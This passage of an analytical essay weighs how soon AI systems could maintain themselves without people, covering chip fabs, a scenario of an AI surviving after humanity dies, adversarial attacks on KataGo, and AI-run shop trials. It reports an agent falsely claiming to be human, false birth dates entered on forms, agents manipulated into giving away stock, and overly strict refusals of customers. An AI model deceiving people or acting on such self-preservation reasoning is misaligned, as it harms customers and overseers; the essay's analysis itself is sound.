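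In a modern chip fab, vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, software decides where each box goes, and very few people need to be on the floor while everything works. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, including technicians who clean and repair the machines and engineers who work out why the share of good chips has fallen. In terms of the closure formula, the plant does nearly all of the routine handling itself, but it would stop within days or weeks if people stopped doing the rest.

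Some of what those people know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. AI Impacts argues that much of the knowledge in chipmaking is tacit and passed on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, for example, Intel built new fabs by reproducing an existing one down to details such as the pipework, because engineers couldn't be sure which details affected the chips. TSMC had similar trouble in Arizona, where it delayed production at a new fab by a year in 2023. It blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and brought experienced technicians over from Taiwan.

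The need for tacit knowledge delayed TSMC's Arizona plant by about a year, but the plant did reach production. TSMC had experts to send, and an AI in a world without people would have none. In a reply to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the essay in which AI Impacts makes its argument, one reader thinks an AI could probably recreate any human know-how if it knew that people once had it and could see and handle things as well as they did.

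That is probably right in the long run, but the learning would be slow. An experiment that needs a finished wafer takes about three months, so ten that depend on each other take two and a half years. An AI could run many experiments side by side and test single steps in hours, so it might learn much faster than a human company. It would also have the manuals, the plant's own records and an intact fab to practise on. Even at the pessimistic failure rate of 9% a year, more than half its chips would still work after seven years. Chips therefore last long enough for an AI to learn to make new ones, provided that it has electricity and a way to do physical work.

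### Byrnes's two robots

In comments on his 2025 post "Foom and Doom", Byrnes described a counter-scenario in which all humans drop dead at once. One AI remains, as capable as John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controlling two robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, they can run another copy of the AI, and they can also build more robots from salvaged parts.

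Byrnes was answering a commenter who thought that robots and chips would degrade within weeks or months without modern industry, and that AI would need 300 to 3,000 years or more before it could keep producing robots. "What exactly is going to break in “weeks or months”?" Byrnes asked. Solar panels can last for 30 years. Ordinary houses contain usable GPUs, and he thinks big data centres hold hundreds of millions more. If one robot breaks, the other can fix it. He added that students have built crude remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can already vacuum and cook a meal.

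The critic replied that the generators would fail and leave the AI without power. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He granted that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful engineer could get round this with car batteries and wire. The critic then said he had not realised that the AI was off the grid. He agreed that, on that assumption, it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, painfully and slowly.

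The concession seems right, because whether the AI industry could survive without people is a separate question from whether a small AI system could. Today's industry would stop within days or weeks if people vanished. A small system that needed very little power could outlast it by using what it left behind, like von Neumann's robot in its sea of spare parts.

A single solar panel could not keep even one current data-centre GPU running continuously. The GPU draws about 700 watts, while a 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a day and a night, so each GPU needs about ten panels. A single copy of one of the largest current models would fill more than 60 of these GPUs and need over 600 panels, or the roofs of 30 or 40 houses. Byrnes expects future AI to need far less computing, and he may be right, but nobody has built such an AI yet.

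Starting with only two robots is also risky. Suppose again that each robot runs for a week on average before breaking down, and that the other needs eight hours to fix it. The second robot then has about a 5% chance of breaking during each repair. After about 12 weeks on average, both would be broken at the same time, with nothing left to fix them. The data centre could therefore still fail within "weeks or months", though not because of the grid. If the robots ran for 1,000 hours between breakdowns, that average would rise to about seven years, leaving plenty of time to build a third and a fourth.

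Another commenter mostly agreed with Byrnes but suspected that robots built from scrap would become less precise and reliable with each generation, and that building them would wear out the original robots. An AI could reduce the problem by using salvaged motors and bearings, which are still of factory quality, and by taking unused ones from warehouses, but only until the supply ran out.

Byrnes expects chips to be harder to replace than solar panels. He suggests making the chips with electron beams, which draw a pattern directly onto the wafer. The machines are far simpler than ASML's and can draw finer lines, but they are so slow that no company would use them for mass production. He therefore imagines warehouses with millions of them.

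An AI that only had to replace the chips it lost might need far fewer machines. A fleet of 100,000 chips that loses 9% a year needs 9,000 new ones. If 60 fit on a wafer, that is 150 wafers, and at 80 layers per wafer, 12,000 layers to draw. If a machine takes two days per layer, the job needs 24,000 machine-days a year, or about 66 machines, and about 660 if only one chip in ten works. The two days are a guess, and drawing the patterns is only one part of making a chip. The AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals and all the other equipment. But keeping a small fleet of chips running is a much smaller task than supplying the world's AI companies.

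This result depends heavily on the AI having human-level skill. It has to diagnose faults it has never seen and improvise repairs from whatever is at hand, which is far beyond what language models have managed with a simulated humanoid. The AI has only two robots, and it could lose one to a mistake that would set a company back an afternoon.

The scenario also needs working robots at the start. If the same AI had the solar panels but no robots, it would run only until a cable came loose, however intelligent it was. Byrnes's reply shows that an AI does not strictly need a grid to survive, but it does not show that intelligence alone is enough.

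The last assumption is that nobody opposes the AI while it works. It can spend 20 years learning to make bad chips because nobody is looking for it. If even a few thousand people survived and wanted to stop it, they could easily smash its solar panels, which would be hard to hide and which two slow robots could not defend. The survivors would also compete with it for batteries, tools and spare parts.

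## Superhuman Go programs and AI-run shops that fail in simple ways

A self-maintaining AI would need robust behaviour as well as robust hardware. Working chips and robots would be little help if it kept ordering the wrong parts, and people could stop it without smashing its solar panels if they found a trick that fooled it every time. A Go program that plays better than any human and a series of small businesses managed by AI show that reliability often lags behind skill.

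### A weak player that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Computers overtook the best humans about ten years ago. KataGo, which is free, is among the strongest Go programs. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches thousands of possible continuations before each move.

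Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing copies of themselves, which forces them to improve at the game in general. This opponent instead played fixed versions of KataGo that could not learn from their losses, beginning with weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it started to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

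The finished attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Yet amateurs beat the attacker easily, even though they lose to KataGo.

The attacker wins by building a small, safe group and letting KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and the attacker captures it. A human player of modest strength would see the danger in time. More searching doesn't solve the problem, because the attack could still win when KataGo ran ten million search steps per move.

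A person can also do this without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program online, and the method also worked on several other superhuman Go programs.

A program can lose like this and still be superhuman because skill is an average over the situations that normally come up. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000. Misjudging it barely lowers KataGo's win rate, and KataGo gets almost no practice with such rings when it plays against itself. But an opponent who can produce a ring in every game will beat it almost every time.

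### Two rounds of defence

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense by training new attackers against the improved versions.

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original target, 2022 | superhuman settings | over 97% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
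| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The defences helped, though the last figure also reflects 16 times as much search by KataGo as in the row above. But 56% is still a terrible result against an opponent of this kind. The new attackers again used rings, but with larger sizes or different shapes inside, and people can handle all of them easily. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general rule. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but new attackers still won roughly four games in five.

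It is unclear whether the current KataGo has the same weakness. There seems to be no published attack on a newer version, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis from that December, still uses the original 97% result as its example. The wider pattern has continued, though. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a cycle in which each defence stops the attacks it was designed for and then fails against a new one. An attacker needs to find only one route that the defender has not covered.

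### A shop in an office fridge

Running a small shop takes much less skill than playing Go at a superhuman level, but the job lasts for weeks and customers can ask for anything. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied the goods and sent people to fill the shelves.

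Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. For one night and part of the next day, it wrote as though it were human and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

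Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it went back to offering them within days. This may be the most worrying of the mistakes for an AI that had to look after itself, because Claudius had correctly diagnosed the problem and planned a solution but still didn't fix it.

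Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used the newer models Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. The agent could now always see what each item had cost, and Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. This simple procedure was among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

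A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

The shop still needed people to check every purchase, stack the shelves and get the agents out of trouble. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing January's price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test a machine in their own newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

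### Larger shops in 2026

By the following summer, an agent in another newsroom was harder to fool. Fortune (2026) describes an editor who forged a letter on hotel notepaper, mentioned senior staff by name, and told the agent to treat a request as official. The agent refused, but it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once.

Andon Labs had also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that was based on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports that the café had made $5,700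 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hopes that much of that spending was for setup.

In August, Luna, an AI agent at the San Francisco shop Andon Market, decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and somebody had to remind it. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Such agents have trouble acting without a direct prompt, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). The shop was still losing money in September, though its employees were happy, according to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer).

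Few of these mistakes come from missing knowledge. A language model can explain why a café without a stove should not order eggs, but Mona failed to make that connection when it placed the order. Similarly, Luna had trouble recalling a rule it had written. Better memory tools would probably help with both problems.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The latest trial removed most of the human help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account and the tools to build a website. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and all 15 lost money.

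| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none, and turned away customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Gemini 4 Neon was more independent, but it twice entered false birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have. Claude Fable 5.2 found real customers but spent too much on advertising. Its best-selling business, which sold $338 worth of funeral programmes, had the biggest loss of the 15 businesses, at $503.

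Three days is a short time for any new business, and many human founders would have lost money too. Claude's results were also closer to break-even than they look. Its five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, while a typical human-run business manages about 4%. At 4%, with the same average sale and no extra costs, revenue would have been

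$698 × 4/1.7 ≈ $1,642,

which nearly covers the spending. Eleven sales are too few to make this precise, and the figures leave out the cost of running the model.

AI-run businesses do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, dealing with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the best score has risen by about $822 a month. But the simulation provides a steady supply of customers, whereas a new online business has to find them. None of the real trials has yet produced a shop that made money without people stepping in.

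### Half the time or four times in five

Shops differ too much from one another to show exactly how fast reliability is improving. METR, the group that investigated the agents at OpenAI, has a more systematic measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

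Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR gets these numbers. The tasks range from small computer operations to machine-learning research, and each model attempts each one about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, (t/h)^b is 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/b) times as long as the 80% horizon. A flatter curve means a wider gap.

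| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | about 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | about 14 |

On these estimates, the gap has widened. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 220-fold and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. The Opus figures date from February 2026, and today's best models surely have longer horizons.

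The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has hardly changed when measured in calendar time. GPT-4's 80% horizon of 37 seconds almost equals the 50% horizon of GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about an hour matches the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a year older. In both cases, it took about a year for success rates to rise from 50% to 80% on tasks of the same length. The ratio between the two horizons grew because models now improve more in a year. Two pairs of models are thin evidence, but they suggest that the delay is steady rather than shrinking.

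The newest ratio is also very uncertain. METR (2026) says that even its updated test has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do, and that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The estimate of 14.5 hours therefore depends on a few very long tasks, and METR's range for it was 6 to 98 hours. Near the bottom of that range, the ratio could be about the same as GPT-4's.

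If an agent had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, the ratio would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, however skilled the agent was. If the widening is real, a ratio of 14 means that the agent fails at some fairly short tasks while completing others many times longer. Some of those short tasks may be faulty, but the agent probably has real weaknesses on others.

### Will reliability catch up?

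If reliability trails skill by a year or so, these failures are only temporary. The time horizons fit this view fairly well, as does Claudius's improvement from its first month to its second phase. The agent at Fortune refused a forgery only months after the one at the Wall Street Journal had given away its stock, though the setups differed and the reporters may have used different tricks.

An AI that had to keep a power station running, however, would need success rates far above 80%, and the delay for those could be much longer than the one-year delay at 80%. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. That is a wild extrapolation, but it shows that an 80% figure is a poor guide to very high reliability. In practice, an agent can check its work and try again, which helps if it notices the mistake and the mistake does no lasting damage.

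KataGo is the best evidence that some weaknesses persist however skilled a system becomes. It was already far better than any human, and neither more search nor more training removed the weakness. The bankrupt vending machine is weaker evidence for this view, because later agents resisted similar tricks. The results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) fit either view. These two models rank highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but neither met the standard for an employee on the organisation's own work.

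Each view is probably right about a different kind of mistake. Mistakes that come up in ordinary work lose money or points, so developers notice them and train them away. Rare mistakes can survive for years until somebody looks for them. An AI in conflict with people would face both kinds. An AI alone on Earth would mostly face the first, because nobody would be searching for its weaknesses, although rust and storms could still create situations it had never met.

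A trick that beats an AI might not work for long. KataGo kept losing to the same trick because it could not learn between games, but a more general AI could study its defeats, as Pelrine studied the attacker's wins. It could also look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploited them. The Go researchers tried something similar by repeatedly attacking and retraining their program, but new attackers still beat it.

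Copying a model makes any remaining weakness more serious. If thousands of agents have the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on most of them, and an agent checking another's work may miss the same mistakes. Claudius's chief executive ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that it had many of the same blind spots. A group of AI systems that had to maintain itself would be safer with several different models, much as a field of mixed crops is less likely to die of a single disease.

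## The debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee over self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee both expect AI to master intellectual work before it can survive without people, but they disagree about how long the gap will last. Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it may last only a few years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects it to last decades and thinks AI may never close it. They debated the question in the magazine Asterisk in 2026.

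### What Cotra means by self-sufficient

Cotra proposed the milestone of a "self-sufficient AI population" in January 2026, partly because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) already existed. Such a population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and build new data centres and power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

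An AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail this test, because passing also depends on which machines are in place. If people were still building and repairing the power plants when they died, the AI might have no robots there and could lose power before it built any. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* quotes a similar definition of AGI from Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, in which the AI has to continue civilisation by itself after humans disappear. Buterin's AI gets a robot body, whereas Cotra's gets only the robots that already exist.

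Cotra thinks companies would deploy AI systems within a couple of years of the systems becoming capable enough, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate, and AI companies could do the work of slow suppliers themselves. Someone who expects deployment to take longer would predict a later date for self-sufficient AI, even if they agree with Cotra about the technology.

### The two forecasts

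Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. In his debate with Cotra, Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's ten-year forecast would mean about 7% a year, and Lee's 20-year forecast would mean at most about 0.5%.

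Cotra gives part of her reasoning in a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, where she divides the automation of any industry into three stages. AI reaches adequacy when it can produce something with no people involved, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the industry down more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner does not help a computer. AI has not even reached adequacy in farming, because tractors and harvesters would produce nothing without people.

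For AI research, Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI would probably need far less data to learn new skills, such as controlling robots. Automating the production of AI, from mines to chip factories, would then mostly require putting the AI to work in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

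Cotra's dates therefore put superhuman AI research about five years before the date by which she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not. Cotra recalls Lee tweeting that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intellectual abilities within ten years. If it did, his median of 50 years for self-sufficiency would leave a much longer gap of about 40 years.

### Why intellectual work is easier to automate

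In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Lee's newsletter reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In the same month, however, language models controlling a simulated humanoid still could not get any laundry into a washing machine.

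Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line. A model can try thousands of approaches and get quick feedback on which ones work. Physical practice is much slower. A robot that attempts a task once a minute needs nearly two years for a million attempts. Ten thousand robots could make a million attempts in under two hours, so the shortage of data should ease once many robots are at work. But companies won't buy many robots until the robots are useful.

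In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Cotra summarises two reasons why real-world testing might limit the speed of progress. Developers have to wait for failures to happen before a system can learn from them, and people may not want to be test subjects. Smarter AI could learn more from each failure, but it would still have to wait for rare failures to happen.

Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to become very intelligent. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, expects the industry to create minds as intelligent as ours in every sense, but thinks they can master the physical world only by interacting with it. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most accounts of an intelligence explosion include a superintelligent AI that could "solve robotics" but don't specify what it would have to solve.

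The technologies behind AI are also improving faster than those behind robots. *The industrial explosion*, an essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. For robots, it estimates one doubling every one to four years. At those rates, a decade would bring at least 15 doublings for AI and between 2.5 and 10 for robots. These figures measure efficiency rather than skill, so they are little help in predicting when a robot will be able to repair a pump, but they suggest that the gap will widen for a while.

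### Who would pay to remove the last workers?

People already keep AI's hardware running, so AI doesn't need to learn how. Unlike a bacterium, which dies if it cannot feed itself, a model that cannot replace a cooling pump can keep running as long as a technician can replace it. Developers train models mainly in skills that customers will pay for, and few customers need an AI that can operate without people.

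Lee thinks companies will mostly pair specialised machines with people. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid and may do 90% of a job, while a person brings it boxes of parts. A company can then expand production without automating the rest.

Chip factories might be an exception. Collier suggested that automating them would be very profitable, because attempts to move chipmaking to the United States keep running into a shortage of trained workers. Lee was unsure that a factory would produce many more chips without people, and suspected that most of its routine work was already automated. The remaining work might depend on the tacit knowledge of experts in Taiwan. Cotra replied that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps to build new factories faster is worth a lot.

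Cotra's argument is stronger than Lee's for fabs, because a shortage of experts is a good reason to train an AI in what they know. The argument is harder to extend to the thousands of ordinary businesses that supply a fab, since a mine with plenty of local workers, for example, has much less reason to automate its last few jobs.

Cotra answers that nobody would have to automate those businesses one at a time. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects general-purpose robots to learn physical jobs in the same way. If that happens, a mine could install robots developed for more profitable work.

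### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee's caution comes from years of writing about robots. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote an article predicting they would soon be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects they needed too much repair and human help for a business with thin margins.

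His other example is Waymo, whose cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago. Reaching 99.99% meant removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and nobody could predict how long that would take. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. Brooks makes the general point that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

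Starship is the weaker of the two examples, because delivering lunch isn't worth much. A robot that could do most physical jobs would be worth far more. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so investors would put up with a lot of repairs.

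Waymo is a better guide to how long it takes to eliminate the last failures. But its cars had to be extremely safe before they could carry passengers, while a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he also expects robots to scale up faster than self-driving cars. Waymo's history may still be the better guide for work on power lines or high-pressure pipes, where one mistake can do serious damage.

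### Would smarter AI make today's robots good enough?

If Cotra is right that poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, a superintelligence could make existing robots far more useful by operating them better, and the gap would shrink. Binder also thinks hardware is not the main obstacle. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build structures under the sea and perform surgery. These machines can do skilled work when a competent person controls them, so a competent AI should be able to use them too.

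Remote control is also evidence against this view. Suppose an operator in a low-wage country earned $5 an hour to control Binder's $30,000 robot, and the robot replaced labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would save $25 an hour and pay for itself in 1,200 hours, or about seven weeks of round-the-clock work. If robot bodies were good enough for most jobs, companies should be using remotely operated robots everywhere. Yet these robots are rare outside places where people cannot easily go.

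The remote connection may cause some of the trouble. The operator sees through cameras, feels little or nothing and works with a delay, whereas an AI running close to the robot could react faster. Still, human operators are generally intelligent and would be cheap to hire, so their absence suggests that better control alone won't make today's robots good enough for most jobs.

However, robots might not need hands as good as ours. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. His objection to today's robots therefore rests more on durability and repair than on dexterity. Intelligence would help by improving designs, but engineers would still have to build the new parts and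 run them until they wore out.

### Skipping robots altogether

Cotra does not think robots are the only route. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to create small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that use common elements such as carbon and oxygen to replicate within hours. Like cells, these machines would avoid much of the problem of closure.

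Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a more extreme view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design its own life forms. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood, and conclude that an AI that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build similar factories for its own purposes.

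Lee responds to the book in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI. The book argues that evolution and AI training are so complex that nobody, however clever, can predict their results in detail. Lee asks why a superintelligence should then be able to predict how a newly designed organism would behave. He argues that it would at some point have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

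This is a good reply to the claim about a week, but a designer doesn't have to predict everything. The minimal cell works even though its makers did not know what some of its genes did. Biology also gives faster feedback than most physical work. An experiment on the minimal cell can cover dozens of generations in a week, while an experiment on a finished chip takes months.

A dividing cell is still far from a machine that can run an AI. The synthetic SpudCell cannot yet make its own ribosomes, and no organism makes computer chips, so the AI would have to either run on living material or use organisms to build ordinary factories. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to become self-sufficient, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares this with flight, where engineers can build airliners but not an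 artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch.

The biological route is the strongest reason to doubt that there will be a long gap, because it could make slow progress in robotics irrelevant. But it is very hard to estimate how likely this route is, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Hossaini's reverse order

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini (2025) argues that lifelike machines could become dangerous before superintelligence arrives. An AI agent works on goals that people give it, while an organism's first task is to maintain itself. Hossaini uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce and can capture energy to do the work that keeps it going. Bacteria meet this definition, but viruses don't because they are inert outside a cell.

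Bacteria and slime moulds had this kind of agency long before any animal could reason. Simple organisms can also behave cleverly. Hossaini cites a study in which bees handled number tasks by flying past the targets in a particular way, which an artificial network of four neurons could also do. In 1998, researchers reported that a crude robot with a simple neural network had learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Hossaini writes that if such a robot could also make its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm without intelligence, as smallpox and zebra mussels have.

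This argument depends mostly on its "if". Avoiding obstacles is easy compared with making motors and circuits, and Hossaini describes no machine that comes close to building its own replacement. Models can already prove famous conjectures, but no robot can yet reproduce, so machines have so far developed in the opposite order, with advanced reasoning before reproduction.

Computer worms are a better example for Hossaini, because they spread without much intelligence. But they use other people's machines and electricity, so they don't meet his definition of an agent. A self-replicating biological machine would meet it and might need no mind at all. But an AI would probably have to be very intelligent to design one, so intelligence would still come first.

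Hossaini proposes rules to stop machines from seeking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to look for unexpected activity on the internet. The rules would target the wrong machines, since a solar-powered lawnmower might break them while a superintelligence running on purchased electricity in a data centre would not. Audits look more useful because unexplained electricity use could reveal a hidden copy of a large model, which needs a lot of power wherever it runs.

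### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Lee thinks that once there is a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. A short calculation shows what growth this requires. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, and the number of doublings is

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3.

| Doubling time | Years to 1 million robots | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion |
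|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 year | 6.6 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 18 months | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 26.6 | 33 |

Lee's 10 to 20 years therefore fits a doubling time of roughly 7 to 18 months, which is already fast. Those years make up less than half of his 50-year median. Most of the rest is the wait for a good enough robot, which Cotra thinks better AI could shorten.

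Recent growth has been even faster. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that annual production had been doubling every six months. They call this trend anomalous because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots is a steadier guide. It reached about 81,000 in 2025 and was doubling every ten months, and the cheapest robots now cost around $1,600.

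Denain and Rivière also looked for physical limits. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints. Each humanoid in their estimate needs six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about three million a year, which is enough for

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids.

Robots with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many gears, which might slow production. But gearboxes are far easier to make than chips, and their supply can grow.

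Denain and Rivière think that if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production then doubled every year and few robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million between about 2033 and 2036, just in time for Cotra's ten-year forecast. Each year's delay in getting a good enough robot would push that date back by about a year, so her forecast allows little delay if AI needs 100 million robots, but several more years if one million would be enough.

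Durability matters less to this calculation when production is growing quickly. If production doubles every year, half of all robots ever made are less than a year old. If each lasts three years, about 88% still work. Wear becomes a much bigger problem when growth stops, or when companies won't buy robots that break too often.

### When robots build robots

All of these estimates assume that people run the factories. In *The industrial explosion*, robots do that work too, so each new robot helps to make more. Hadshar and Davidson expect this loop to start after AI has automated most intellectual work and to grow more slowly at first. US manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of its buildings and equipment, so if they were used only to make more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They estimate that better management by AI would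 shorten this to roughly one year.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, with the doubling time halving after every one to five doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the time halves after every three. Then 13.3 doublings take about

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.08 ≈ 5.7 years,

instead of 13.3. The last doubling would take about three weeks, which is hard to believe for machines made of steel. If a doubling could never take less than six months, about as long as it takes to build a factory today, the total would be about eight years.

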